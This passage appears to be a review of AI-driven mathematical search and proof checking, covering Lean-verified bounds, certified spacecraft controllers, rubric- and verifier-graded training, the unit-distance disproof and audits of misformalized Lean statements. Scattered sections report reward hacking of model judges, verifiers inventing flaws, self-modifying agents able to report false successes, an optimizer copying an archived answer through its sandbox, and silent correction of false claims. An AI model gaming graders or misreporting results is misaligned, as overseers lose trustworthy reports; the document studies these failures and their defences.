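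For the inequality with 1.15, the written paper covers only large t and refers readers to the Lean proof for the rest. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) soon followed with a short written proof that replaces 1.15 with 9/8. It also extends the result to constrained problems, using the agent's schedule. Cai and Zheng point out that methods combining anchoring with a look-ahead step achieve the best possible rate, 1/t², for the same squared quantity. The agent therefore settled an open question about an algorithm that is slower than these methods.

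### Tightening published proofs

Li, Saha and colleagues applied their method to two constants. Grothendieck's constant measures how far the solution of a hard optimization problem can differ from that of an easier, relaxed version. Jean-Louis Krivine proved in the 1970s that it is at most about 1.78221, and a 2011 paper showed that it is strictly smaller, but not by how much. The researchers worked through that paper's argument and obtained a first explicit improvement of 9.56 × 10⁻³³. Their agents increased that improvement to 10⁻¹⁷. For Korenblum's constant, from complex analysis, the agents raised the lower bound from 0.3554 to 0.356565.

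The agents worked on a blueprint, a Lean file that follows the structure of the published proof and leaves its estimates open to improvement. One model chose an estimate to sharpen, a second edited the Lean code, and a third ran the checks. Lean is slow at large numerical calculations, so the file states some numerical lemmas as axioms, and the interval arithmetic library Arb verifies them separately. The file also assumes some background facts. The bounds therefore depend on Arb and these assumptions, as well as on Lean's kernel and its three standard axioms.

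To find out which parts mattered, the researchers restarted both searches from intermediate values with comparable budgets. For Grothendieck's constant, they tracked an error term that should be small.

| Version | Error term, starting at 1 | Korenblum bound, starting at 0.35646 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |
| One model with feedback | 0.004 | 0.35648 |
| Independent attempts, no feedback | 0.071 | No improvement |
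| Full system without the blueprint | No improvement | No improvement |

Without the blueprint, the agents wrote 5,646 lines of valid Lean on the Korenblum problem but had no intermediate estimate to sharpen. The comparison has only one run per version, so it's weak evidence about the smaller differences.

Other researchers have since improved on both results. The best upper bound on Grothendieck's constant is now 1.7799, which improves on Krivine's bound by more than 10¹⁴ times as much as the agents' bound did. A different method has raised the Korenblum bound to 0.4263. A score based on one proof can guide a search toward the best version of that proof, but it can't show that another approach would do far better.

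*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) uses proved bounds to design new algorithms. The system starts with random search, which needs about 2ⁿ evaluations on a problem of size n, and must find an algorithm with a better running time proved in Lean. It never runs the algorithms to compare them. Of 15 runs, 12 finished with a proved bound. The theorems count only how often an algorithm evaluates a candidate solution and ignore all other computation. Only 9 of the 12 bounds were polynomial without relying on this uncounted computation, which shows that even a correctly proved score can leave out computation that matters.

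### Controllers with certificates

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) searches for spacecraft controllers, which are rules that set thrust from the craft's current state. Each candidate includes a certificate, a function V whose value must decrease as the craft approaches its goal.

Suppose a position error z becomes 1.2z + u after each time step, where u is the thrust. The controller u = −0.7z halves the error at each step, so the certificate V = z² falls to a quarter of its value. This proves that an error of 1 drops below 0.01 within 7 steps. With u = −0.9z, the guarantee improves to 4 steps. The search adjusts the numbers in the controller and the certificate together to improve this kind of guarantee.

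For docking and pursuing a moving target, a checker using exact fractions tested every certificate in milliseconds, without calling Lean. A fixed template then used the same calculation to build a Lean proof for the best run of each method. For controlling the craft's orientation, the search used rounded arithmetic, and the researchers rechecked the winners with exact arithmetic.

One docking experiment tested whether the check is needed during the search or only at the end. Both versions ranked controllers by simulated cost and changed them in the same way, but one reserved half the places in its population for certified candidates. This version found new certified designs in every run, while the other found none. The researchers then tried to certify the 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search and succeeded for only 2. This is the most direct evidence here that an exact check should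 influence selection, although it covers one task and one type of certificate. Some of the other 9,397 may be safe for reasons that this type of certificate cannot express.

The evidence that language models improve the search is weaker. On docking and pursuit, the two strongest models beat the standard classical methods in every run, but a classical optimizer that chose certificates for the same objective closed most of the gap. On orientation control, every search typically did worse than a hand-tuned controller.

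The guarantees also depend on the physical model. When Jain and colleagues changed how their equations approximate continuous motion in discrete steps, the ranking of the best pursuit controllers changed. In a separate test, one optimizer read an archived answer that its sandbox let it access. The certificate check could not detect this because a copied answer can be valid.

### Counting proved theorems

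Another way to get a graded score from Lean is to count how many theorems in a large set the prover can prove. Someone else supplies these theorems, unlike the lemmas in a proof sketch, so the prover can't inflate the count by choosing trivial ones.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, studied agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and proof strategy. They selected agents by the share of 76 theorems each one proved. The first agent tried each theorem once and did not repair failed proofs. An agent that edits its own code could report false successes, so a separate program that the agent cannot change puts each proof back under the original statement and runs Lean again. This program rejects `sorry` and any command that could replace the theorem with a different one.

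The set of theorems becomes harder over time. When the best agent proves more than 30% of them, the system retires some that every agent in that generation solved. Harder theorems replace them once the best agent has mastered 70% of the current level. To keep scores comparable, the system tests the best agent on both sets. If it proves 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, every score on the new set is multiplied by 40/32, or 1.25. The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

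r × c / (1 + k),

where r is its share of proved theorems, c is the accumulated correction for difficulty, and k is the number of children it already has.

After 15 generations, the best agent from the search with a changing set of theorems proved 45.1% of 244 separate test problems, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. The best agent from a search with a fixed set proved 32.0%. This comparison somewhat favours the changing set because the researchers tested only two agents from the fixed search and more from the other. Each search also ran only once. The first agent was deliberately simple, and a system with a human-designed strategy has proved 99.2% of the same benchmark.

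### What these designs require of a problem

A search for better bounds needs a number to improve and a statement that people can write in advance, using definitions that Lean already has. It also needs a starting point that earns some score, such as a published proof with loose estimates or a set of theorems that the first agent can partly solve. Preparing these takes expertise. Li, Saha and colleagues had to decide for each constant which parts of the proof the agents could edit and what would count as an improvement.

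Many research questions have no such number. A statement such as the theorem on log-concave sequences that AlphaProof Nexus proved is either true or false, and a proof of part of it has no obvious numerical value. Finding a useful definition or explaining why two theories resemble each other doesn't even start from a fixed statement. Search may also only partly solve a problem that does have a number. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for a 2025 IMO problem when the grid's side is a perfect square, but it couldn't prove that no better tiling exists.

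Researchers can sometimes invent a score for a yes-or-no question, but a good score may not mean that the answer is close. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 17 points in the plane, no three on a line, with as few convex hexagons as possible among them. It found a set with only one. No search could have reached zero, because mathematicians had already proved that any 17 such points contain at least one convex hexagon.

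## Experiments in which a model or a person grades informal proofs

A search can score proofs without Lean by having a model or a person read them in ordinary language and mark them, as examiners do at olympiads. The case for keeping this kind of judged fitness is strong, largely because a formal proof can be much longer than an informal one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in an answer of about three pages, which OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reprints. The first complete Lean version has 1.2 million lines because it includes proofs of deep theorems that the answer only cites.

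An informal proof can use any published theorem or definition, so a search can work in areas that Mathlib doesn't cover. General models can also draw on all their training data, most of which is not in Lean. A grader can give three points out of seven for a good start, while Lean rejects any unfinished proof. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving*, add that formal search requires many checks and a translation step, which increase the resources it needs and make it harder for people to work with.

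### Rubric rewards in QED-Nano

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of the same name, with 4 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs. They collected about 5,000 problems and had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking rubric for each. The rubric for one problem about a sequence gives 1 point for an initial inequality, 4 for showing that the sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and mistakes that cap the score.

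In each training step, QED-Nano writes 16 proofs of the same problem, and a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores each from 0 to 7 using the rubric. Training then makes the proofs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the average is 3, a proof with 5 points counts as +2. Subtracting the average removes any error common to all 16 scores, such as one extra point each, so only errors that favour some proofs over others affect training.

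Before this stage, the model had learned to imitate several thousand proofs by a much larger model, DeepSeekMath-V2. The results after each stage were:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After rubric rewards | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With about 22 times as much computation per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

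Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in the first two benchmarks. Since it also wrote the training rubrics, some of the gain could reflect biases in its grading. The third benchmark compares final answers with known ones, so the rise from 57.5% to 67.5% is better evidence that training with the rewards improved the model's mathematics. On IMO-ProofBench, the rewards made almost no difference unless the model also had more computation.

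### The trained verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained both the prover and the grader, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier then learned to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so predicting 1 for a proof the expert had scored 0.5 gave a reward of 0.5.

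A verifier can exploit this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0 while inventing the flaws it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark that the meta-verifier gave the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

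The prover has to write a proof and then grade it. If the proof's score is s and the reward for the self-assessment is z, the prover receives

0.76s + 0.24z.

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the prover describes its flaws accurately and 0 if the prover calls it perfect, so the prover has a reason to admit mistakes.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The researchers began to label new proofs by running the verifier many times and asking the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

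Judged fitness can also require a lot of computation. For the hardest contest problems, the researchers ran a search that used the verifier's score as fitness. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 in total. In every later round, the search kept the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws, to produce 512 revised proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

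### How accurate the graders are

Expert graders agree far more about olympiad proofs than conference reviewers do about papers. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to make 48 test proofs, each with a known deduction. The correlation between two experts' marks was 0.89, compared with 0.14 for the conference reviewers in Baumann's data. The experts also agreed with each other better than any tested model did. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, human judges marked fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain.

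Model graders agree well with human graders on a model's average mark. Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader marked 840 solutions by 14 public models, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that its average marks for each model had a correlation with human marks of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal models from the company's work toward IMO gold, the correlation was 0.87. Averaging cancels out many errors on single proofs, but a search has to choose between single proofs, and for those the same paper recommends human checking in addition to automatic grading.

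QED-Nano's developers tested their grader, GPT-OSS-20B, on 438 human-marked solutions to 22 contest problems. They subtracted each problem's average from both sets of marks to measure the errors that matter for training. With the best of five prompts, the grader's marks still differed from the human marks by an average of 1.21 points out of 7. They accepted this error because the grader was fast and the larger model they tried was hardly better.

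Models seem particularly weak at assigning partial credit. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably flag wrong solutions, including subtly wrong ones, but misjudge how many points those solutions deserve. This matters less in a search for complete proofs than in training, which relies on the intermediate marks.

A grader's accuracy on its tuning examples can also overstate its accuracy on a larger set. In one of Wahi's systems, which was not mathematical, a judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of all 54.

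### When proofs exploit the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so the error E in the earlier formula S = Q + E is the sum of bias and noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises the average bias, for instance by making answers longer or more flattering.

Grading a proof repeatedly reduces only the verifier's random errors. If a verifier misses a flaw 80% of the time and its misses are independent, the flawed proof's chance of passing all 64 of 64 readings is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million. But if the verifier always misses the flaw, 64 readings are no better than one.

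*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges comparing an answer with a reference solution would accept a phrase that introduces reasoning with no reasoning after it, or even non-word symbols. A model trained against such a judge can collect rewards without solving anything, just as Wahi's rewriting loop raised its score with keywords alone.

The evidence from olympiad proofs is more reassuring. One of QED-Nano's developers, who had long experience of marking model-written proofs, reviewed a sample and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit Gemini 3 Pro's grading. The developer and Gemini usually agreed, although Gemini was sometimes too generous. They disagreed most on a 2025 IMO geometry problem, where Gemini gave the proof 7 points and the developer gave it 0. The proof defined D as a constant, later used D² for the same constant, and skipped long stretches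 of algebra.

Another proof relied on the false claim that arctanh is convex between −1 and 1. The model calculated the first derivative, which is positive there, and presented it as the second derivative. The model-based check missed this error, but Lean would have rejected the proof.

The human review also had limits. For one long coordinate calculation, the reviewer gave full marks with the comment "I will simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct". Qu and colleagues don't think the model was deliberately deceiving its grader, since other models attempt similar calculations. But if the model and its grader both miss the same kind of error, it would go unnoticed in a proof that is too tedious for people to check.

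### Contest and research results in ordinary language

Informal systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level at the 2025 IMO, each solving five of the six problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved the first five too. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked its top-rated proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier used to train it. Its advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because the verifier marked those proofs.

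Gao and colleagues entered their system, Intern-S1-MO, in the 2025 China Mathematical Olympiad under the contestants' time limit and marking rules. It scored 102 out of 126, and the gold threshold was 78. During its search, the system stores each lemma with a confidence score, which is the fraction of repeated model checks that judged it correct. Seed-Prover 1.5 also stores lemmas, but it uses Lean to decide which ones to keep. Intern-S1-MO's training reward also came from a model verifier, and the researchers describe that reward as noisy.

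Research proofs are harder to grade because there is no official solution. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems for the First Proof project. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems. Having three experts grade each problem is feasible for a final exam but not for a search that produces thousands of candidates.

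### The unit distance disproof

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the exponent would tend to 1. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that a general-purpose model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n.

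The grid does well because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so the steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) have the same length. These repeats come from primes that split in the Gaussian integers (the numbers a + bi with a and b integers), such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i).

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger number systems, whose size is measured by a degree f. A fixed set of primes splits into more and more factors as f grows. Different choices of factors produce at least e^(γf) numbers of absolute value 1, for some γ above zero, and each of these acts as a step of length 1. The proof then constructs n points in the plane with at least ½ n e^(γf/2) pairs joined by such steps. A packing argument shows that n is at most e^(Bf) for some constant B. So e^f is at least n^(1/B), and the number of pairs is at least

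½ n^(1 + γ/(2B)).

Another AI wrote the problem statement given to the model, and an AI pipeline graded the model's answer. OpenAI's mathematicians examined the proof only after the pipeline had indicated high confidence, and outside experts examined it after them. The model had worked on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't include the number of wrong answers the pipeline also approved. The case therefore shows that a model grader can pick out a correct research proof, but not how often it makes mistakes.

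Human checking also improved the proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version. The model's proof controlled many primes at once, and Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. Sawin also showed that δ can be 0.014, whereas the original proof gave no explicit value. Verifying the first version in Lean would not have produced either improvement.

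### What the Lean versions assumed

Eight days after the announcement, a company called Logical Intelligence published a Lean proof of 33,087 lines, written by its Aleph Prover system. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) lists the two theorems that this version assumed without proof. Both concern a group's d, the smallest number of generators it needs, and r, which measures how many relations between them define it:

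- **The Golod–Shafarevich inequality** applies to any nontrivial finite group whose order is a power of a prime. It gives d² < 4r.
- **Shafarevich's bound** applies to a particular symmetry group attached to a number system F and an odd prime p. It gives r ≤ d + r₁ + r₂ − 1 + ε. Here r₁ and r₂ count the real embeddings of F and the pairs of complex ones, and ε is 1 if F contains a primitive p-th root of unity and 0 if not.

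In OpenAI's proof, p = 3, r₁ = 3, and r₂ and ε are both zero, so r is at most d + 2. Making the chosen primes split adds at most 3d²/100 relations. For large d, the total is still less than d²/4. By the first theorem, a finite group cannot have so few relations, so this group is infinite, which gives number systems of arbitrarily large degree.

Lean had thus checked that the two theorems imply the disproof, but not the theorems themselves or whether their formal statements matched the textbooks. Kevin Buzzard found errors in the statements of the assumed theorems after Aleph Prover's first attempt, and the system corrected them in its second. Such errors are dangerous because a false assumption can let Lean accept a proof of any statement.

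On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof with no assumptions beyond the standard axioms. Buzzard's post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Sol, guided by Alexeev, wrote the proof's 1.2 million lines in three weeks. By comparison, Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years. The proof includes hard theorems from global class field theory, the branch of number theory behind Shafarevich's bound. A year earlier, formalizing that theory had seemed to Buzzard "like a fantasy".

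The formal statement of the disproof is short but easy to get wrong. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, wrote one for a public benchmark and pointed out that it uses Lean's type for the Euclidean plane. On pairs of real numbers, ℝ × ℝ, Mathlib's distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. If half of n points lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and half on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1), then under this distance every point on one segment is at distance 1 from every point on the other, which gives n²/4 pairs. This easy construction would prove a formal statement written with ℝ × ℝ without disproving the actual conjecture.

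The choice of claim also matters. Erdős originally conjectured the bound n^(1 + C/log log n), and refuting it requires a weaker result than a fixed gain δ in the exponent. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a Lean proof of this weaker result that uses only the standard axioms and is based on a one-page argument by L. Alpöge.

### Checking during the search or at the end

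A search that checks proofs only at the end needs to formalize just the winner. If OpenAI's search had required complete Lean proofs, this argument could not have passed until someone had built the missing number theory. Late checking can also be quick. In July 2026, Sol answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck with a 12-page counterexample. In an ordinary group of order 4, the fourth power of every element is the identity, but Sol found a group scheme (a generalization from algebraic geometry) of order 4 for which this fails. Buzzard declined to read the 12 pages and asked for Lean code. He received a 1,076-line file four hours later and took less than five minutes to review its statement and compile it. But a search that checks late may use its whole budget building on a false lemma. AlphaProof's disproofs can reveal such lemmas early.

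An informal search can use mathematics that no formal library contains. This advantage is shrinking, since a model formalized the missing class field theory within weeks. But formalizing proofs that need new libraries may remain too much work to do for every candidate.

A search guided by a grader tends to let through invalid steps, which an exact check at the end removes. A search that uses Lean throughout tends to find misformalized statements. Using Lean only at the end should reduce this second problem too. In the earlier illustration, 51% of the proved statements were misformalized because faithful ones were so much harder to prove. If a correct informal proof raises the success rate on faithful statements to 50%, the same as for misformalized ones, the misformalized share falls back to 5%. But if the informal proof is wrong, a system that may revise the statement until Lean accepts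 a proof can still end with a misformalized statement.

Few experiments compare the approaches on equal terms. For grading, *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used GPT-5.4 to find the first error in a written proof, with and without Lean. The version with Lean splits the proof into small steps, translates the doubtful ones into Lean, and has a model score whether each translation is faithful before it uses Lean's result. It gave exactly the right verdict on 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, against 72.3% without Lean, and on 84.5% of 200 university problems, against 75.0%. Both versions used the same model and proofs, but the Lean version did much more work per proof, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

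The controller experiment by Jain and colleagues compared early and late checks within the same search method. Early checking did clearly better, but the candidates were not proofs of theorems. At the 2025 IMO, Lean-based and informal systems attempted the same problems, and both kinds solved five of six. Their models, training and budgets differed, and people translated the statements for Harmonic's Lean-based Aristotle. None of these experiments tested one model twice on the same theorems with the same budget, once with Lean checking during the search and once with a grader followed by formalization.

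## Audits of how often formal statements miss the intended claim

Audits have found that from about 1% to more than 60% of formal statements miss the intended claim, depending largely on who wrote the statements and what the auditors counted as an error.

### Aristotle on 823 textbook problems

Harmonic's prover Aristotle can translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a GitHub post, describes a test of Aristotle on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were correct, so it proved the wrong statement for at least 30% of them.

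One problem concerns a balance with two pans and one weight each of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The claim is that these can weigh any positive whole number of units in exactly one way, if weights may go in either pan. An object of 5 units, for example, goes in one pan with the weights 1 and 3 and balances the 9 in the other. In symbols, every n has exactly one representation

n = e₀ + 3e₁ + 9e₂ + 27e₃ + …,

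where each e is −1, 0 or 1.

Aristotle proved that every n has such a representation, but the statement it proved left out uniqueness. Uniqueness needs a separate argument. The remainder of n on division by 3 determines e₀, the remainder of (n − e₀)/3 determines e₁, and so on. In Lean, such an omission can be as small as writing `∃` ("there exists") instead of `∃!` ("there exists exactly one").

The post does not name the judges or explain how they decided which statements were correct. Its author was also promoting a competing translation service, which scored 97.4% on the same problems. Some of the failures are unfinished work. In two of the three published examples, Aristotle proved helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem, an omission a reader would notice more easily than a missing "exactly one".

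*Beyond Compilation* reports a smaller test with a clearer method. Three blinded reviewers scored Aristotle's translations of 60 randomly chosen textbook statements. Of the 53 translations that compiled, a majority of the reviewers judged 6 (11%) unfaithful. The two tests used different problems and perhaps different versions of Aristotle, so both figures could be right.

### Corrections to benchmarks

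Published benchmarks also contain many incorrect statements, including some benchmarks that researchers have used for years. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared all 488 contest problems in miniF2F with their Lean versions by hand and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Many of these had made the problem easier, for instance by including the answer contestants had to find or by covering only non-negative numbers. Another 16 problems were unprovable because of mistakes such as missing brackets.

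They then had a model translate each problem into Lean before proving it, and gave no credit for proofs of heavily simplified versions. With the strongest pair of translator and prover, 77.5% of the original test problems ended in a proof that Lean accepted, but only 49.2% earned credit. The same pair earned credit for 69.7% of the corrected problems and 61.5% of the problems in a stricter version that restored the original contest wording.

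*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audits five benchmarks, including miniF2F, more mechanically. Programs looked for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be zero, and tried to prove each one harmless. They produced 4,833 warnings on 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, which contained about 10,000 problems. Most of the warnings indicate only possible faults, but in 398 cases the programs demonstrated a fault, for example by finding a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Half of the 398 were in one benchmark that had declared facts as axioms, which any proof could then cite.

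To see how such faults affect scores, the auditors corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterward, one solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead. Pass rates fell when the auditors switched to a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the statements are right.

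The *Formal Conjectures* repository is a special case because its maintainers keep looking for errors, using human reviewers, outside mathematicians and regular runs of automatic provers. They have recorded 291 corrected misformalizations in a collection of 7,559 statements. At least 83% of the 291 were plain translation errors, in which the source text was accurate and explicit. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 merged corrections and 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026. The two counts evidently follow different rules, and neither gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain.

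Browning and colleagues' own dataset gives a better idea of how often experts make mistakes. They spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal and reviewed every one in depth. Then they used two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for errors, for example by proving or refuting special cases. The models found mistakes in the Lean statements for 11 of the 50 papers (22%), and the researchers confirmed and fixed them.

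In another 7 papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1, so a faithful formal statement of it would have been false.

### Translations by newer models

Benchmark audits check finished statements, but a search that formulates its own conjectures constantly needs new translations. *Beyond Compilation* tests such translations on 227 statements from four university textbooks. It accepts a translation if the translation compiles and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The researchers then looked for real errors among the translations that compiled but were not accepted.

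| Translator | Compiled | Accepted | Errors found among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean and search tools | 198 | 131 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 3 |

People checked all the rejected translations in the second row, so at least 27% of the statements that this agent got to compile were wrong. In one of them, G is a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses, and the conclusion is that G contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points, so people don't always agree about faithfulness either.

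For the other rows, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were the reviewers, and GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest translators. The two reviewers found about five out of six errors in translations that people had already labelled. The newest models therefore seem to make far fewer mistakes, at least on such material. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

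### Silent correction

A faithful translation of a false claim is also false, but translators sometimes produce a true statement instead. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each result. If the translation of an altered step could be proved, the translator had almost certainly corrected the step, because about 98% of the alterations did make the step false.

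In one example, the original step correctly derives the value 45 from 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version changes 45 to 51. The translator Kimina declared x to be a real number in the original step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered step's hypothesis is contradictory and the false conclusion follows from it.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean silently corrected many false steps. Goedel, the best of the four at translating true steps, also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer than any of the specialized ones.

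Silent correction also happens with real student errors. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step and gives them feedback. They studied 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course. Two researchers who knew the course judged the translations, and the instructor settled their disagreements. They found that the tool unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (nearly 19%).

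In 12 cases, the cause was the loop that revises a translation until it compiles. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean cannot compile that product, so the loop corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes.

Overall error rates don't reveal this problem because most test sets contain only true claims. It matters most where claims are often false, as in a search that generates conjectures, because a silent correction can turn a false conjecture into an apparent theorem. Silent corrections can also mislead graders such as FaithSieve that use Lean to find errors in written proofs.

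### What automatic tests can miss

*Formal Conjectures* uses small test theorems to check whole conjectures, as well as definitions, against known cases. For example, it can list a conjecture about Hadamard matrices of size 4k with the solved cases, up to k = 166, and the first open case, k = 167. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) automates the test for definitions that Mathlib lacks. Its system, Theo, writes several standard lemmas about each new definition and rejects versions for which it can't prove enough of them. However, a proof may fail only because the prover is weak, and a definition can pass every test and still be wrong in an untested case. As with the integer sequences, such tests also miss errors elsewhere in the theorem.

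**Disproof.** A prover can try to refute the statement. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project on the equations of plasma physics in which this worked well. Aristotle proved 111 of the 220 lemmas it was sent and disproved 28, often because the lemma lacked a hypothesis, such as that a function is measurable. The disproofs took a median of 29 minutes. The other 81 lemmas remained undecided, and Aristotle typically spent more than five hours on a lemma before giving up. Disproof can expose only false statements, so it would never catch the missing "exactly one" in the problem about weights, where the weaker statement is true.

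If a problem has only one answer, a faithful formal statement of it cannot be provable with two different answers. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, use this fact to find errors in formal statements. One of their problems is to find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The formal statement left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

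The test flagged 225 translations of contest problems, 6.1% of those it examined. Two model judges agreed that 187 of these were unfaithful and that 17 were faithful. When the researchers told the judges that two answers had passed and asked why, both reversed their verdicts on all 17. Two accepted answers already prove that something is wrong, so the original verdicts are better evidence about the judges than about the test. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, the test flagged only 1.8% of 626 problems.

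These percentages are minimums, because the prover may fail to find the second proof and a wrong statement may still have only one answer. The test also doesn't apply to problems that ask only for a proof, which include most research claims.

A model can translate the Lean code back into ordinary language, and a second model can compare the result with the original. Theo does this with two different models, which also compare the Lean code directly with the source. It first deletes all comments from the code, because a comment may describe the intended claim even where the code differs from it. This check can still miss errors, because code can read correctly and mean something else. For example, Gemini gave 10 out of 10 to the translation "closed under inverses", which is a natural reading of the faulty matrix statement.

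**Equivalence to a reference.** Lean can check a proof that a new statement and a trusted reference imply each other. As with AlphaProof's translator, two easy theorems can pass this test without having the same meaning. More often, the test fails to recognize a good translation. *Beyond Compilation* paired 183 translations accepted by the judges with 40 expert-confirmed translations of the same statements. Lean-checked proofs established equivalence for only 113 of the 183 pairs, and for just under half of the pairs whose translations were written differently. The method also needs a reference statement, which a new conjecture doesn't have.

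Mohammad and Sheikh test a translation's consequences, so they don't need a reference. A model lists statements that should follow from the intended claim and others that should not, and Lean's automatic tactics check which ones follow from the translation. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, this caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a model judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. The comparison favours their method, since they designed its test statements around the kinds of error that the benchmark labels. Any statement implies every true theorem, so the test works only because each attempt at a proof stops after 30 seconds. It also misses errors of convention that don't affect what is provable.

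### When a model judges faithfulness

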